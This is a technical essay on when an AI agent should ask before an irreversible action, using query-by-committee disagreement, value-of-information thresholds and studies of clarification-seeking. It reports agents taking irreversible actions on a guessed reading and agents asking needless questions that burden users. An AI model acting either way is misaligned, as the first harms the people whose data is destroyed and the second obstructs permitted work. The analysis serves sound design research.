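# Committee disagreement as a signal that an AI agent should ask before an irreversible action

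## When does an AI agent need to ask before it acts?

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or sending messages, as well as producing text. Some of these actions can't be undone, and people often phrase their instructions loosely, so an agent that misunderstands an instruction can do permanent damage. It could avoid this by asking the user first, but an agent that asks about every instruction is of little use. Its developers therefore need a way to decide which instructions call for a question.

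One proposal borrows from query by committee, a machine learning method in which several models trained on the same data vote and a human supplies the answer where they disagree. For an agent, the committee would be a set of models, or repeated samples from one model, that judge the same instruction separately. Disagreement, the extent to which their answers differ, would be the signal to ask. How useful that signal is depends on the kind of mistake it is meant to prevent.

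### An instruction with several readings

Suppose a user asks an agent to "delete the old customer accounts". The agent has full access to the customer database, and the deletion is permanent. "Old" could mean the 400 accounts that customers have closed, the 3,000 that nobody has used for a year, or the 1,100 left from a previous system, and some accounts belong to more than one group. If the user meant the closed accounts and the agent deletes the unused ones, at least 2,600 customers with open accounts lose their records.

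Each of these interpretations is a reading, which means an interpretation of an instruction that is specific enough to determine what the agent would do. "Remove what is out of date" is too vague to count, because an agent would have to decide something further before it could turn it into a database command. An instruction is ambiguous when it has more than one plausible reading and those readings lead to different actions. If the closed accounts, the unused accounts and the accounts from the previous system were all the same 400 rows, the word "old" would be just as vague, but the agent would have nothing to ask about. The readings must also be plausible, because grammar alone permits some that hardly anyone would intend, such as the accounts of elderly customers. No formula settles which readings are plausible, and two careful people could disagree.

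An action is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone, or if undoing them would take far more work or do far more harm than asking first. This depends on the system as much as on the command. Deleting accounts is arguably reversible if the company keeps a copy and an engineer can restore them in ten minutes, but it counts as irreversible here if restoring them means rolling back the whole database and losing a day of orders. An agent therefore needs to know something about backups, and about what else a deletion sets off, before it can tell whether the deletion is reversible.

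### Missing facts and faulty reasoning

An agent can also wreck the same database because it lacks a fact or reasons badly, and asking the user is a poor remedy for either problem. An agent told to delete every account closed before 2024 may not know which column holds the closing date, but it can inspect the database and find out. Or it may know the column and understand the request but write the comparison the wrong way round, so that the command deletes the accounts closed since 2024. A trial run on a copy would catch that mistake. With "delete the old customer accounts", however, the agent could know every row in the database and make no reasoning errors and still not know what to delete, because only the user knows what "old" was meant to cover.

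The line between ambiguity and a missing fact is not always sharp. If the user complained in writing last week about leftovers from the previous system, an agent that reads those messages has good reason to choose one interpretation, so what looked like ambiguity was partly a missing fact. An agent should check the material it can access before it asks, and treat as ambiguous only what that material cannot settle.

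The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, drew part of this distinction. It separated cases in which the assistant misunderstands the task, with a hypothetical deletion of files as the example, from "execution errors", in which the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly. OpenAI told the assistant to guard against misunderstanding by working out "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and asking clarifying questions as appropriate. Its measures against execution errors included controlling side effects, avoiding factual and reasoning mistakes, and expressing uncertainty. This division counts missing facts and faulty reasoning as execution errors, which is reasonable if the purpose is to decide when the user has to be involved.

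Some experimental evidence supports treating ambiguity as its own problem. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators marked which questions have several valid answers. "Who was the president?" is ambiguous, for example, because the answer depends on the year. The sample included 575 ambiguous questions, which split into 2,460 more specific ones. The models answered once from memory and once with relevant Wikipedia passages. On average, the passages raised accuracy from 54% to 67% on the unambiguous questions, but only from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that the ambiguous questions remain limited by "missing intent rather than missing knowledge". They did not test this explanation separately, but it is plausible, since more text about presidents would not help a model determine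 which year the questioner had in mind.

### Two ways to fail

An agent that uses a committee to decide when to ask can make two kinds of mistake. The first is a missed ambiguity, where the agent should have asked but acted because the committee agreed. In the example, every committee member takes "old" to mean unused for a year, so the agent deletes 3,000 accounts without asking. This would still be a missed ambiguity if the user had meant exactly that, because the agent would have been right only by luck. The second is a needless question, one whose answer would not have changed what the agent should do. An agent asks a needless question if it asks which accounts count as old when all the plausible readings pick out the same rows.

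Needless questions have real drawbacks. Microsoft's *Disambiguate before acting*, a design pattern for teams that build AI products, warns that clarification dialogues interrupt the user's flow, and advises using them cautiously and avoiding endless loops of clarification. Needless questions probably also make users less attentive over time. After approving ten pointless ones, a user may not read the eleventh carefully, even if it is the one about the customer accounts.

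When an action is reversible, it often makes sense for an agent to act on the most likely reading of an instruction, because the user can correct a mistake after seeing the result. If the agent archives all the unused accounts and the user objects that only the closed ones were meant, the agent can restore the rest with little wasted effort. If the agent had permanently deleted the accounts, the objection would come too late. A needless question takes about a minute of the user's attention in either case, but a missed ambiguity does more harm when the action is irreversible. An agent facing a permanent step should therefore accept more needless questions in order to miss fewer ambiguities.

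### What developers tell their models

The companies that train the leading models have published guidance that supports asking in some cases and discourages it in others. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic released in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models and is used in training them. It tells the model to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, "neither too literally nor too liberally", and adds: "Claude should ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity." But it also lists asking clarifying questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the behaviours that make the model annoying and less useful.

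Askell and Carlsmith are more cautious about irreversible steps. They list "avoiding drastic, catastrophic, or irreversible actions" among the behaviours they call broadly safe. They want the model to give proper weight to how much worse an unrecoverable situation is than a bad but recoverable one, and to accept "a worse expected outcome for a reduction in variance", especially in novel or unclear situations. They summarise this as "If in doubt, don't". They have much larger dangers in mind than the loss of a customer database, but the same reasoning applies. An agent that always acts on the most likely reading of its instructions may do best on average and still occasionally destroy something irreplaceable. Asking first is slightly less convenient each time, but it helps avoid such losses.

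Askell and Carlsmith also want the model to raise concerns before it begins a task, just as a surgeon should decline an operation beforehand instead of stopping partway through. A half-finished action can do more harm than either finishing it or never starting, so the agent in the example should ask before it deletes the first row. Asking also requires someone to answer, and they note that some businesses run the model in automated pipelines with no human user. Unless the instructions or the context show otherwise, they want the model to assume that a person may be there, because wrongly assuming that nobody is there is the riskier mistake.

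In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said agents are expected to fill in the details of underspecified instructions on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI then revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argued that models taking more consequential actions must understand human intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment when the instructions don't cover a situation. The revised guidance follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization.

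The 2025 passage on clarifying questions therefore belongs to a superseded text. How much of its substance changed is a matter of judgement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, though he also discusses changes such as a new taxonomy of risks. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, and so give little guidance in difficult cases. This weakness matters here because an ambiguous order to delete something is difficult when the relevant considerations conflict.

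### From guidance to a trigger

All of this advice depends on the agent noticing the ambiguity. Microsoft says explicitly that its pattern is for systems that can compute their own uncertainty and list probable alternative interpretations. The design team then sets how uncertain the system must be before it asks. It is not clear that language models meet Microsoft's condition, and even when they do, they may notice an ambiguity and still not ask about it.

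When Su and Cardie asked models outright whether a question was ambiguous, most recognized the ambiguous ones reasonably well, often classifying 60–80% of them correctly. But when simply given the same questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of them. The models that asked for clarification most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given the Wikipedia passages, perhaps because relevant text suggested that the question had an answer. An agent working in a database full of relevant data might also ask less often, since a column labelled "last login" makes it very easy to act on one reading of "old".

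These figures may well understate how often current agents would ask before a permanent deletion. The models tested include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the current ones, and the test consists of factual questions, where a wrong guess does little harm and no action follows. But the gap between recognising an ambiguity and acting on it is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to one model's default behaviour. Having a single model label each instruction as ambiguous or clear wouldn't be enough either, because most of the models did noticeably worse on the unambiguous questions and called many of them ambiguous. An agent that followed such labels would miss fewer ambiguities but ask many needless questions.

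With a committee, the agent decides whether to ask the user by comparing what several models would do, which is more mechanical than asking a model whether it feels uncertain. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed procedures of this sort. *Claude's new constitution* explains that rules can work badly in unforeseen situations, but it also says that they make most sense where errors are serious enough for predictability to become critical. Permanent deletion is plausibly such a case. A harder problem is that the committee may consider too narrow a range of options. Microsoft's list of common pitfalls includes offering the user options that are "not sufficiently diverse", and a committee can fail in the same way before the user sees any options, if none of its members thinks of the accounts from the previous system.

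Under the proposed rule, several models separately interpret the user's instruction before the agent takes an irreversible action. If their interpretations would lead to different actions, the agent asks the user which one they meant. Otherwise, it goes ahead.

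## How does query by committee choose its questions?

Asking when models disagree comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples a person will label. In speech recognition, recordings are cheap to collect but expensive to have people transcribe, so it makes sense to request only the transcriptions that would improve the program most. Active learning aims to learn from few answers, whereas an agent would ask to avoid doing damage. In both cases the program asks nothing when its models agree, so there must be a reason to treat agreement as a sign that they are right.

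### The original algorithm

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes a learner that has to discover a hidden yes-or-no rule. A teacher can give the correct answer for any input. Each candidate for the rule is a hypothesis, and the version space is the set of hypotheses that give the correct answer on every labelled example seen so far.

The algorithm repeats four steps:

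1. Draw an even number of committee members at random from the version space.
2. Find an input to which half the members answer "yes" and half answer "no".
3. Ask the teacher for the correct answer.
4. Add the answer to the training data and draw a new committee from the hypotheses that remain.

Ideally the learner would calculate how much of the version space each possible answer would eliminate, but for most models of interest the version space has too complicated a shape for this. The committee is a random sample of the version space, so the learner can use it to make an estimate instead. If the members split evenly, the whole version space probably does too, and a larger committee makes the estimate more reliable.

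### What an even split is worth

Suppose that a fraction x of the version space answers "yes" to some input, and that every remaining hypothesis is equally likely to be the true rule. The teacher will then say "yes" with probability x, and that answer will leave a fraction x of the version space standing. Information theory measures the gain by counting how many times the answer halves the set of candidates. This comes to −log₂ x bits for a "yes" and −log₂(1 − x) bits for a "no". Weighting each by its probability gives the expected gain:

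H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

When x is one half, either answer removes half the candidates, and the question yields one bit, the most a yes-or-no question can yield on average. When x is 0.9, the likely "yes" yields 0.15 bits and the unlikely "no" yields 3.3, for an average of 0.47. When x is 1, the whole version space agrees and the question yields nothing, because the learner can already infer the answer. That inference is valid only if the true rule is in the version space.

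### Guessing a threshold

The simplest case Seung and colleagues worked through is the high-low game. The teacher has a secret threshold between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" to any number at or above it. The version space is always an interval, running from the largest number that received a "no" to the smallest that received a "yes". Asking about the midpoint cuts the interval in half.

The learner's error is the chance that it misclassifies a new random number using a threshold picked at random from the interval. It makes a mistake when the number falls between its threshold and the true one. Two random points in an interval are on average a third of its length apart, so the error is a third of the interval's length. After m midpoint questions, the error is 2⁻ᵐ/3, or about 0.03% for ten questions.

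If the learner asks about random numbers instead, its average error after P questions is 2/(3(P + 2)), or 5.6% after ten questions. It would need 2,046 random questions to match the error it reaches with ten midpoint questions. Most random numbers fall outside the interval, where the learner can already work out the answer from earlier ones, and useful questions become rarer as the interval shrinks.

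Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for perceptrons, simple classifiers that add up weighted inputs and output "yes" if the total is positive. The error eventually fell exponentially with the number of examples when a committee chose the questions, but only in inverse proportion to that number when the questions were random. Until the number of examples exceeded roughly the number of weights, a committee of two did about as well as random questioning. Good questions also take longer to find as training goes on, because a learner that screens random inputs has to wait longer for one that splits the committee.

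### A committee of two

The 1992 results for perceptrons relied on approximate methods from statistical physics. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved a more general version for the smallest possible committee. Their algorithm takes inputs one at a time from a random stream:

1. Take the next input and draw two hypotheses at random from the version space.
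2. If the two give the same answer, discard the input and move on.
3. If they differ, ask the teacher, and remove every hypothesis that got the answer wrong.
4. Stop once the two have agreed on more than t inputs in a row, and make predictions with a hypothesis drawn at random from what is left.

The limit t depends on the largest error the user will tolerate, ε, on the acceptable chance of failure, δ, and on the number of questions so far, n:

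t = (1/ε) ln(π²(n + 1)²/(3δ))

For an error of 1% and a failure chance of 5%, a learner that has asked ten questions stops after about 900 agreements in a row. This is enough because the true rule is assumed to be a random draw from the same version space as the two members. The chance that the members disagree on a new input therefore equals the chance that one of them disagrees with the truth, which is its error rate. If that rate were above 1%, a run of 900 agreements would happen less than once in 8,000 attempts.

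This equality lets the learner treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. It comes from the assumption about where the truth lies, and would fail if the members resembled each other more than they resembled the truth.

Freund and colleagues then showed that the algorithm stops reasonably soon if each question yields at least a fixed amount of information on average. The total information in the labels of m random inputs grows only with the logarithm of m. The questions are a subset of those inputs, so their answers cannot contain more information than that. If each answer still yields a fixed amount, the gaps between questions must grow exponentially. To reach an error of ε, the number of inputs the learner must look at grows roughly as 1/ε, but the number it asks about grows only as log(1/ε).

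The condition holds in some important cases. In a shorter account from 1992, *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, Freund, Shamir and colleagues calculated that two members gain about 0.84 bits per question in the high-low game. For a family of problems closely related to perceptrons, the gain is at least 0.67 bits in any number of dimensions. However, the constants in the 1997 theorem are very loose. For a single threshold, with an error of 1% and a failure chance of 5%, the theorem allows nearly 500 questions, although six midpoint questions would be enough. It is a better guide to how the number of questions grows than to how many a learner needs.

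### Informative questions can be the wrong ones

The two-member algorithm waits for suitable inputs to turn up. Constructing the most informative question directly can go wrong, as Freund and colleagues showed with an example. Suppose there are two secret thresholds, and each input is a number with a label indicating which threshold applies to it. Both kinds of input are equally common. The version space is now a rectangle, with one side for each threshold.

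A question at the midpoint of either side halves the rectangle and gives one bit of information. A learner that chooses questions only by information gain has no reason to prefer either side, so it may keep asking about the first threshold. After 20 such questions, the rectangle has less than a millionth of its original area. But the error is a sixth of the sum of the two sides, and the second side still has length 1, so the learner remains wrong on about 17% of inputs no matter how many more questions it asks about the first threshold.

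Screening a random stream avoids this problem. Once the first threshold is nearly settled, the two members almost never disagree about it, and nearly all the questions concern the second. The committee's questions then reflect the inputs on which the learner will have to make predictions. More recent methods still have the problem. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) argue in *Test Distribution–Aware Active Learning* that the examples most informative about a model's parameters may not be the most informative for prediction, for instance when the available examples are more spread out than the cases the model will face.

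### Measuring disagreement

Two members either agree or differ, but a larger committee can be divided to different degrees. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, measured this by vote entropy. If V(y) of the k members vote for answer y, and there are c possible answers, the normalised vote entropy is

D = −Σ (V(y)/k) log(V(y)/k) ÷ log min(k, c)

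where the sum runs over the answers. It is 0 when all the members vote alike and 1 when they are as divided as possible. Take five models that interpret "delete the old customer accounts", with closed, unused and previous-system accounts as the three possible readings. If four models choose the unused accounts and one chooses the closed ones, D is 0.46. If all five choose the unused accounts, it is 0.

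Argamon-Engelson and Dagan studied problems in which the right answer varies by chance, so no example can completely rule out a hypothesis. They replaced the version space with a probability distribution over models and drew committee members from it. They tested the method on labelling the words of English sentences as nouns, verbs and so on. Every variant they tried needed substantially less labelling to reach a given accuracy than training on all the text in order, and the simplest, a committee of two, did very well.

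A vote ignores how confident each member is. McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, used a measure that takes confidence into account. Let Pᵢ(y) be the probability that member i gives to answer y, and let M(y) be the average of these probabilities over the committee. The average divergence from the mean prediction is

(1/k) Σᵢ Σ Pᵢ(y) log(Pᵢ(y)/M(y))

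where the inner sum runs over the answers. It is 0 when all members give the same probabilities, and it grows as they move away from the average.

A third measure is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member: how much learning the answer would reveal about which member is right. With H for the entropy of a set of probabilities, it is

H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(Pᵢ)

The first term is the uncertainty of the committee as a whole, and the second is the average uncertainty of its individual members. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) builds a method on this quantity, replacing the committee with the full distribution over a model's parameters. The method favours inputs on which individual models are confident but contradict one another. For a finite committee whose members count equally, splitting the logarithm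 in the divergence formula gives the difference between these two terms, so the two measures are the same.

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan compared vote entropy with the uncertainty of single models using three coins of different colours and a committee of four. Each member estimates each coin's chance of heads and votes for heads if its estimate is above one half. The last column below is derived from the same estimates.

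| Coin | Estimated chance of heads | Vote entropy | Average uncertainty of one member (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.123 |

Each member is very unsure how the red coin will land, but they all agree that heads is the better bet, so more flips would probably not change the prediction. A single model's uncertainty therefore doesn't show whether a question is worth asking. Votes can also mislead, as the blue coin has the highest possible vote entropy only because the members' nearly identical estimates fall on either side of one half. Mutual information ranks the green coin far higher because the members' predictions for it differ substantially. Houlsby and colleagues found that committees relying on votes usually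 did only slightly worse than their own method, but did poorly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points at the boundary between the two classes.

The choice of measure is secondary for an agent's committee. All three measures are 0 when the members give the same answer with the same confidence, so none can reveal a mistake that every member makes in the same way.

### What the method assumes

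The guarantees rest on three assumptions: the true rule is among the hypotheses the committee can represent (realisability), the teacher's answers are free of noise, and the members are drawn at random from the full version space. In their 1992 paper, Freund and colleagues called the first two together "our main unrealistic assumption".

A single wrong answer can cause lasting errors. Suppose the true threshold in the high-low game is 0.3 and the teacher mistakenly says "no" to 0.5. The learner discards every threshold up to 0.5, including the true one. It then asks about 0.75, 0.625 and so on, gets a correct "yes" each time, and settles just above 0.5. It will misclassify a fifth of all inputs, even though its conclusion is consistent with every answer it has received.

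Sollich (1995), in *Asking Intelligent Questions*, a doctoral thesis on the statistical mechanics of such learners, called these "self-confirming hypotheses far from the truth". In a perceptron with two weights, a learner that assumed noiseless answers kept a permanent error when 10% or 20% of the answers were wrong. With 20% wrong, learners that assumed a noise rate of 1% also got stuck, while random examples brought the error steadily towards zero. When the assumed rate was close to the true one, the error under committee-style questioning fell exponentially. The method can therefore cope with noise, but only if the learner assumes roughly the right amount.

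The assumption about random draws can be partly relaxed. Freund and colleagues showed that the learner needn't know exactly how probable each hypothesis is. If it underestimates the probability of the true hypothesis by a factor of at most λ, it has to examine about λ² times as many inputs but asks hardly any more questions. In practice, few committees are random draws from a version space. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes committees of models that differ in their random starting points, training settings or subsets of the data. Such models may differ in ways that have little to do with what the data leave open, and it is not clear how far the guarantees apply to them.

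Realisability is harder to relax. The result about λ does not cover a learner that gives the true rule zero probability, because that learner underrates the rule by an infinite factor. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, warned that his criteria for choosing informative data all assume a correct hypothesis space, which "may prove to be their main weakness". Sollich and Saad (1994), in *Learning from Queries for Maximum Information Gain in Imperfectly Learnable Problems*, found a separate problem with learners too simple to reproduce the teacher's rule. Even when the general form of that rule was known, choosing the questions most informative about it led to larger errors than using random examples, because the choice did not depend on the learner's progress.

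### A committee that never asks

A small change to the high-low game shows what happens without realisability. Each committee member still has a single threshold and labels everything above it "yes", but the true rule is "yes" only between 0.45 and 0.9.

The learner first asks about the midpoint, 0.5, and the teacher says "yes". Every remaining threshold lies at or below 0.5. The teacher answers "no" to the next three questions, at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and "yes" to the fifth, at 0.46875. The members then all lie between 0.4375 and 0.46875, and further questions bring them closer to 0.45.

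Above 0.9, the correct answer is "no" and every member answers "yes". They have agreed about that region since the first question, so the learner never asks about it and stays wrong on a tenth of all inputs. No single threshold would make fewer errors than 0.45, but the members' disagreement no longer indicates how many errors remain. With a tolerance of 1%, the two-member algorithm would stop after a long run of agreements, although its actual error was about ten times the limit.

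Two members drawn at random usually reach the same result. In about 6% of runs, an early question falls above 0.9. The teacher's "no" eliminates every lower threshold, and the committee ends up answering "no" to almost everything. It is then wrong on about 45% of inputs, again with no disagreement.

Random questions would be more likely to expose the problem. Among 20 random inputs, there is an 88% chance that at least one lies above 0.9. The "no" for that input would contradict any "yes" at a lower number, showing the learner that no single threshold fits its data. The committee is efficient because it skips inputs on which its members agree, but only those inputs could have revealed their shared mistake.

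Adding more members of the same kind would not help, because a hundred thresholds near 0.45 agree above 0.9 just as two do. If members could also represent an upper limit, that limit could still lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1 after the same five answers. They would then disagree about that range, and the resulting questions would locate the boundary at 0.9. In the database example, the missing upper limit corresponds to an interpretation that none of the models includes, such as the accounts left over from the previous system.

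## How does disagreement become a rule for asking before acting?

A learner in the high-low game uses the answer about one number for every later number, so it makes sense to ask the question that eliminates the most hypotheses. An agent that asks which accounts count as old needs the answer for a single deletion. It might reuse the answer, but it would have reason to ask even if it never received another instruction, because the deletion is permanent.

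An agent also does more harm than an active learner when it should have asked and didn't. The algorithms in *Activized Learning* (2011), a theoretical study of active learning, infer a label without asking wherever the remaining hypotheses agree. If the inference is wrong, the learner misclassifies some inputs until someone notices and retrains it. If an agent wrongly infers what "old" means in the same way, it will have deleted the accounts by the time anyone notices. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues for building abstention into autonomous agents, points out that an early irreversible action can also limit which corrections are possible later in the task.

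Houlsby and colleagues contrasted methods that minimise the expected loss from a learner's decisions with methods that minimise uncertainty about the model itself. They preferred to reduce uncertainty, partly because it is often unclear in advance how people will use a learner or how much harm its mistakes will do. An agent about to delete accounts has a specific decision to make and can at least estimate the damage, so it can value a question by comparing expected losses directly.

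### When a question is worth its cost

Let p(r) be the probability that the user meant reading r, and let L(a, r) be the loss if the agent takes action a when the user meant r. If the user will answer truthfully and the answer will settle the reading, the agent should ask when

minₐ Σᵣ p(r) L(a, r) − Σᵣ p(r) minₐ L(a, r) > c

The first term is the expected loss of the best action available now. The second is the expected loss if the agent chooses its action after hearing the answer, and c is the loss from asking the question. All three need a common unit, such as minutes of work.

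Suppose a wrong deletion loses the company 2,000 minutes, a correct one loses nothing, and a question takes 2 minutes. If the agent's preferred reading has probability p, acting now has an expected loss of 2,000(1 − p) minutes, and acting after a truthful answer has none. The agent should ask unless its reading is at least 99.9% likely. If it were archiving the accounts instead, and a mistake took 20 minutes to reverse, it could act at 90%. In general, the required probability is 1 − c/L, where c is the time a question takes and L is the time lost to a mistake. A design team that follows the pattern from Microsoft therefore can't use a single uncertainty threshold for both archiving and deletion.

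Sometimes the best action now is one that fits a less likely reading of the request. Suppose the agent thinks it 90% likely that the user meant the unused accounts and 10% likely that they meant the closed ones, and every closed account is also unused. Deleting all the unused accounts has an expected loss of 200 minutes. Deleting only the closed ones does no harm under either reading, though the user may have to request the rest. If that request takes 5 minutes, the expected loss is 4.5 minutes, and asking first is still worthwhile. If it takes 2 minutes, the expected loss falls to 1.8 minutes, and the agent should delete the closed accounts without asking.

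*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns a simpler version of this idea into a test for language models. A model should act if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. It should ask when each preference can be satisfied but no single action suits them all. If the request is infeasible, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints. On problems such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, models could identify cases that called for a question or a changed constraint, but they also intervened when an acceptable action already existed. An agent that compares readings without checking for a shared safe action would also intervene unnecessarily.

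The formula assumes the user answers correctly. If users choose the wrong option 1% of the time, a question cannot reduce the chance of a wrong deletion much below 1%. It is then worth asking only when the preferred reading is less than about 98.9% likely. Above that, an answer that contradicts the agent is more likely to be a slip than a correction. The agent would do better to show the user exactly which accounts it is about to delete, because that makes a slip less likely.

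Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a rule of this kind with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent lists possible user intentions and has the language model assign a probability to each. It then simulates the answers to each candidate question and asks the question with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for asking. If no question has a positive net benefit, the agent acts.

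One experiment mixed two versions of Twenty Questions. A correct guess earned 1 point when the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and 10 points when it had to diagnose one of 15 medical conditions. An agent that asks until it reaches a fixed confidence level ignores this difference. The agent that calculated the value of each question kept asking about the medical condition for several rounds after the fixed-confidence agent had stopped.

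Across four tasks and several penalties for asking, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, it scored 5.01 in the mixed game, against 3.65 for the best alternative. But when the penalty was 0.10 points, it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it lost 0.96 points while an agent that never asked scored zero. The formula depends on the accuracy of the model's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found to be lower for medical conditions than for animals. A 99.9% threshold is especially demanding because the agent must distinguish an error rate of one in a thousand from one in a hundred.

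### What unanimous votes can establish

A committee offers another way to estimate the probabilities. Let q be the chance that a member chooses a different reading from the one the agent prefers. The share of dissenting votes estimates q, but q can be above zero even when no one dissents. Nine independent members all choose the preferred reading with probability (1 − q)⁹, which is still about 5% when q is 28%. Nine unanimous votes therefore rule out only values of q above 28% at 95% confidence. For n unanimous votes, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

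| Unanimous votes | Upper limit on the chance of another reading (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty-nine votes would be enough for the archiving task, but the deletion needs about 3,000.

This arithmetic assumes that the votes are independent, but models with similar training data give correlated votes, which carry less information. It also assumes that committee members choose another reading as often as users mean one. If a tenth of users mean the accounts from the previous system but no member ever chooses that reading, 3,000 unanimous votes will produce a limit of 0.1%, which is a hundred times too low.

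The limits in the table also don't account for what the agent knew beforehand, so they are pessimistic when there are good records. Suppose 1% of a company's deletion requests have a second reading that users intend 30% of the time, and the rest are clear. After nine unanimous votes, the chance that the user meant something else is about 0.01%, and the agent can go ahead. If 20% of requests have such a second reading, the chance is 0.3%, and the agent should ask. A small committee can therefore be enough for a permanent deletion, but only if the votes are independent and the company already knows that ambiguous requests are rare.

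A dissenting vote is much more informative. One dissent among nine suggests roughly an 11% chance of another reading, a hundred times the limit for the deletion. For irreversible actions, the agent can therefore ask whenever anyone dissents, and needs no finer measure of disagreement. Some of these questions will be unnecessary. If each member misreads a clear instruction 2% of the time, nine members will produce at least one dissent on 17% of clear instructions. At 2 minutes per question, that averages 20 seconds per clear instruction, which is a small burden as long as users keep reading the questions.

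Running the committee also takes time and money. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) rejects repeated sampling because drawing several samples at every step multiplies the cost of a long task. The objection is weaker if the committee runs only before irreversible actions. A task of 50 steps with one deletion would then need nine extra model calls instead of 450.

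### Comparing effects instead of wording

The agent also has to decide when two members' plans count as different. "Remove dormant accounts" and "purge customers inactive for 12 months" may select the same 3,000 rows, while two members who write "delete the old accounts" may delete different ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, includes the instruction "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. Members could describe all three in nearly the same words.

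In the database example, each member could write its deletion command, and the agent could run only the part that selects accounts, then compare the lists and any side effects, such as automatic emails to the customers. The comparison also shows how much a difference matters. A difference of one test account hardly justifies a question, but a difference of 2,600 open accounts does.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to rely on outputs alone. It studies methods that generate several clarified versions of a question, answer each one, and treat differences between the answers as a sign of ambiguity. These methods can miss an ambiguity when the model lacks the knowledge to answer one version and reuses its answer to another. They can also report a false ambiguity when the model answers two equivalent versions differently.

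Both problems could affect an agent. A committee member might correctly think of the accounts from the previous system, fail to find the column that identifies them, and fall back on the date of last login. Its command would then match the other members' commands. Each member should therefore state its reading before writing the command, so that the agent can notice when different readings produce identical plans.

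Nahum and colleagues also discuss readings that give the same answer for now. "The tallest building in the world" may be the same building whether height means the tip or the highest occupied floor, but a later question could make the distinction matter. Likewise, two definitions of "old" that select the same rows today may select different ones later, so an agent saving the command to run every month should find out which definition the user wants.

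Their alternative compares the clarified versions directly instead of comparing answers. On three sets of questions about text, images and databases, it ranked an ambiguous input above a clear one 63% of the time, compared with 61% for methods that compared answers. Guessing would give 50%, so neither is a strong detector. The test also counted any ambiguity, while an agent needs to find the ambiguities that would change what it does. It is probably best to decide whether to ask based on an action's effects, and to use the stated readings as an additional check.

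### Choosing one question

Sometimes an instruction contains several ambiguities and the agent can ask only one question. Suppose the user says "delete the old customer accounts and tell the team". The agent has a 5% chance of having misread "old", which would lose the user 2,000 minutes, and a 50% chance of having the wrong team, which would take 10 minutes to fix. The uncertainty is 1 bit for the team and only 0.29 bits for "old", so an agent that chose the most informative question would ask about the team. But asking about "old" would save 100 minutes on average, compared with 5 for asking about the team.

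Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, studied a related problem in which a system may ask about only a fixed share of its inputs. They argued that it should choose the inputs where clarification would most improve the result, which rules out those where the model merely lacks a fact. Their method simulates several exchanges with a user and measures how much the user's apparent intentions vary. With questions allowed on 10% of inputs, it improved results twice as much as choosing inputs at random. But it treats all mistakes as equally serious, so an agent would still have to multiply the chance of a mistake by its severity.

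### When every member says 50/50

Suppose nine models each assign equal probability to "old" meaning closed or unused. The committee's average prediction and each member's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. But if acting on the wrong reading wastes 2,000 minutes, acting on either one has an expected loss of 1,000 minutes, which a 2-minute question would prevent.

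Now suppose that five members of a ten-member committee are certain that "old" means closed and the other five are certain that it means unused. Mutual information is at its maximum of 1 bit, but the average prediction is still 50/50, so the expected loss is unchanged and the decision rule treats this committee like the previous one. Mutual information differs between the two because it is meant to find inputs from which the model can learn. Houlsby and colleagues designed their measure to exclude noise such as the flips of a fair coin.

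An ambiguous instruction differs from a coin flip because the user knows the answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to treat uncertainty in language model agents, describes underspecified requests as neither strictly aleatoric (inherent randomness) nor strictly epistemic (a gap in the model's knowledge). Further training would not remove the uncertainty, but asking the user a follow-up question could. A measure that classes the ambiguity as random noise would discard it.

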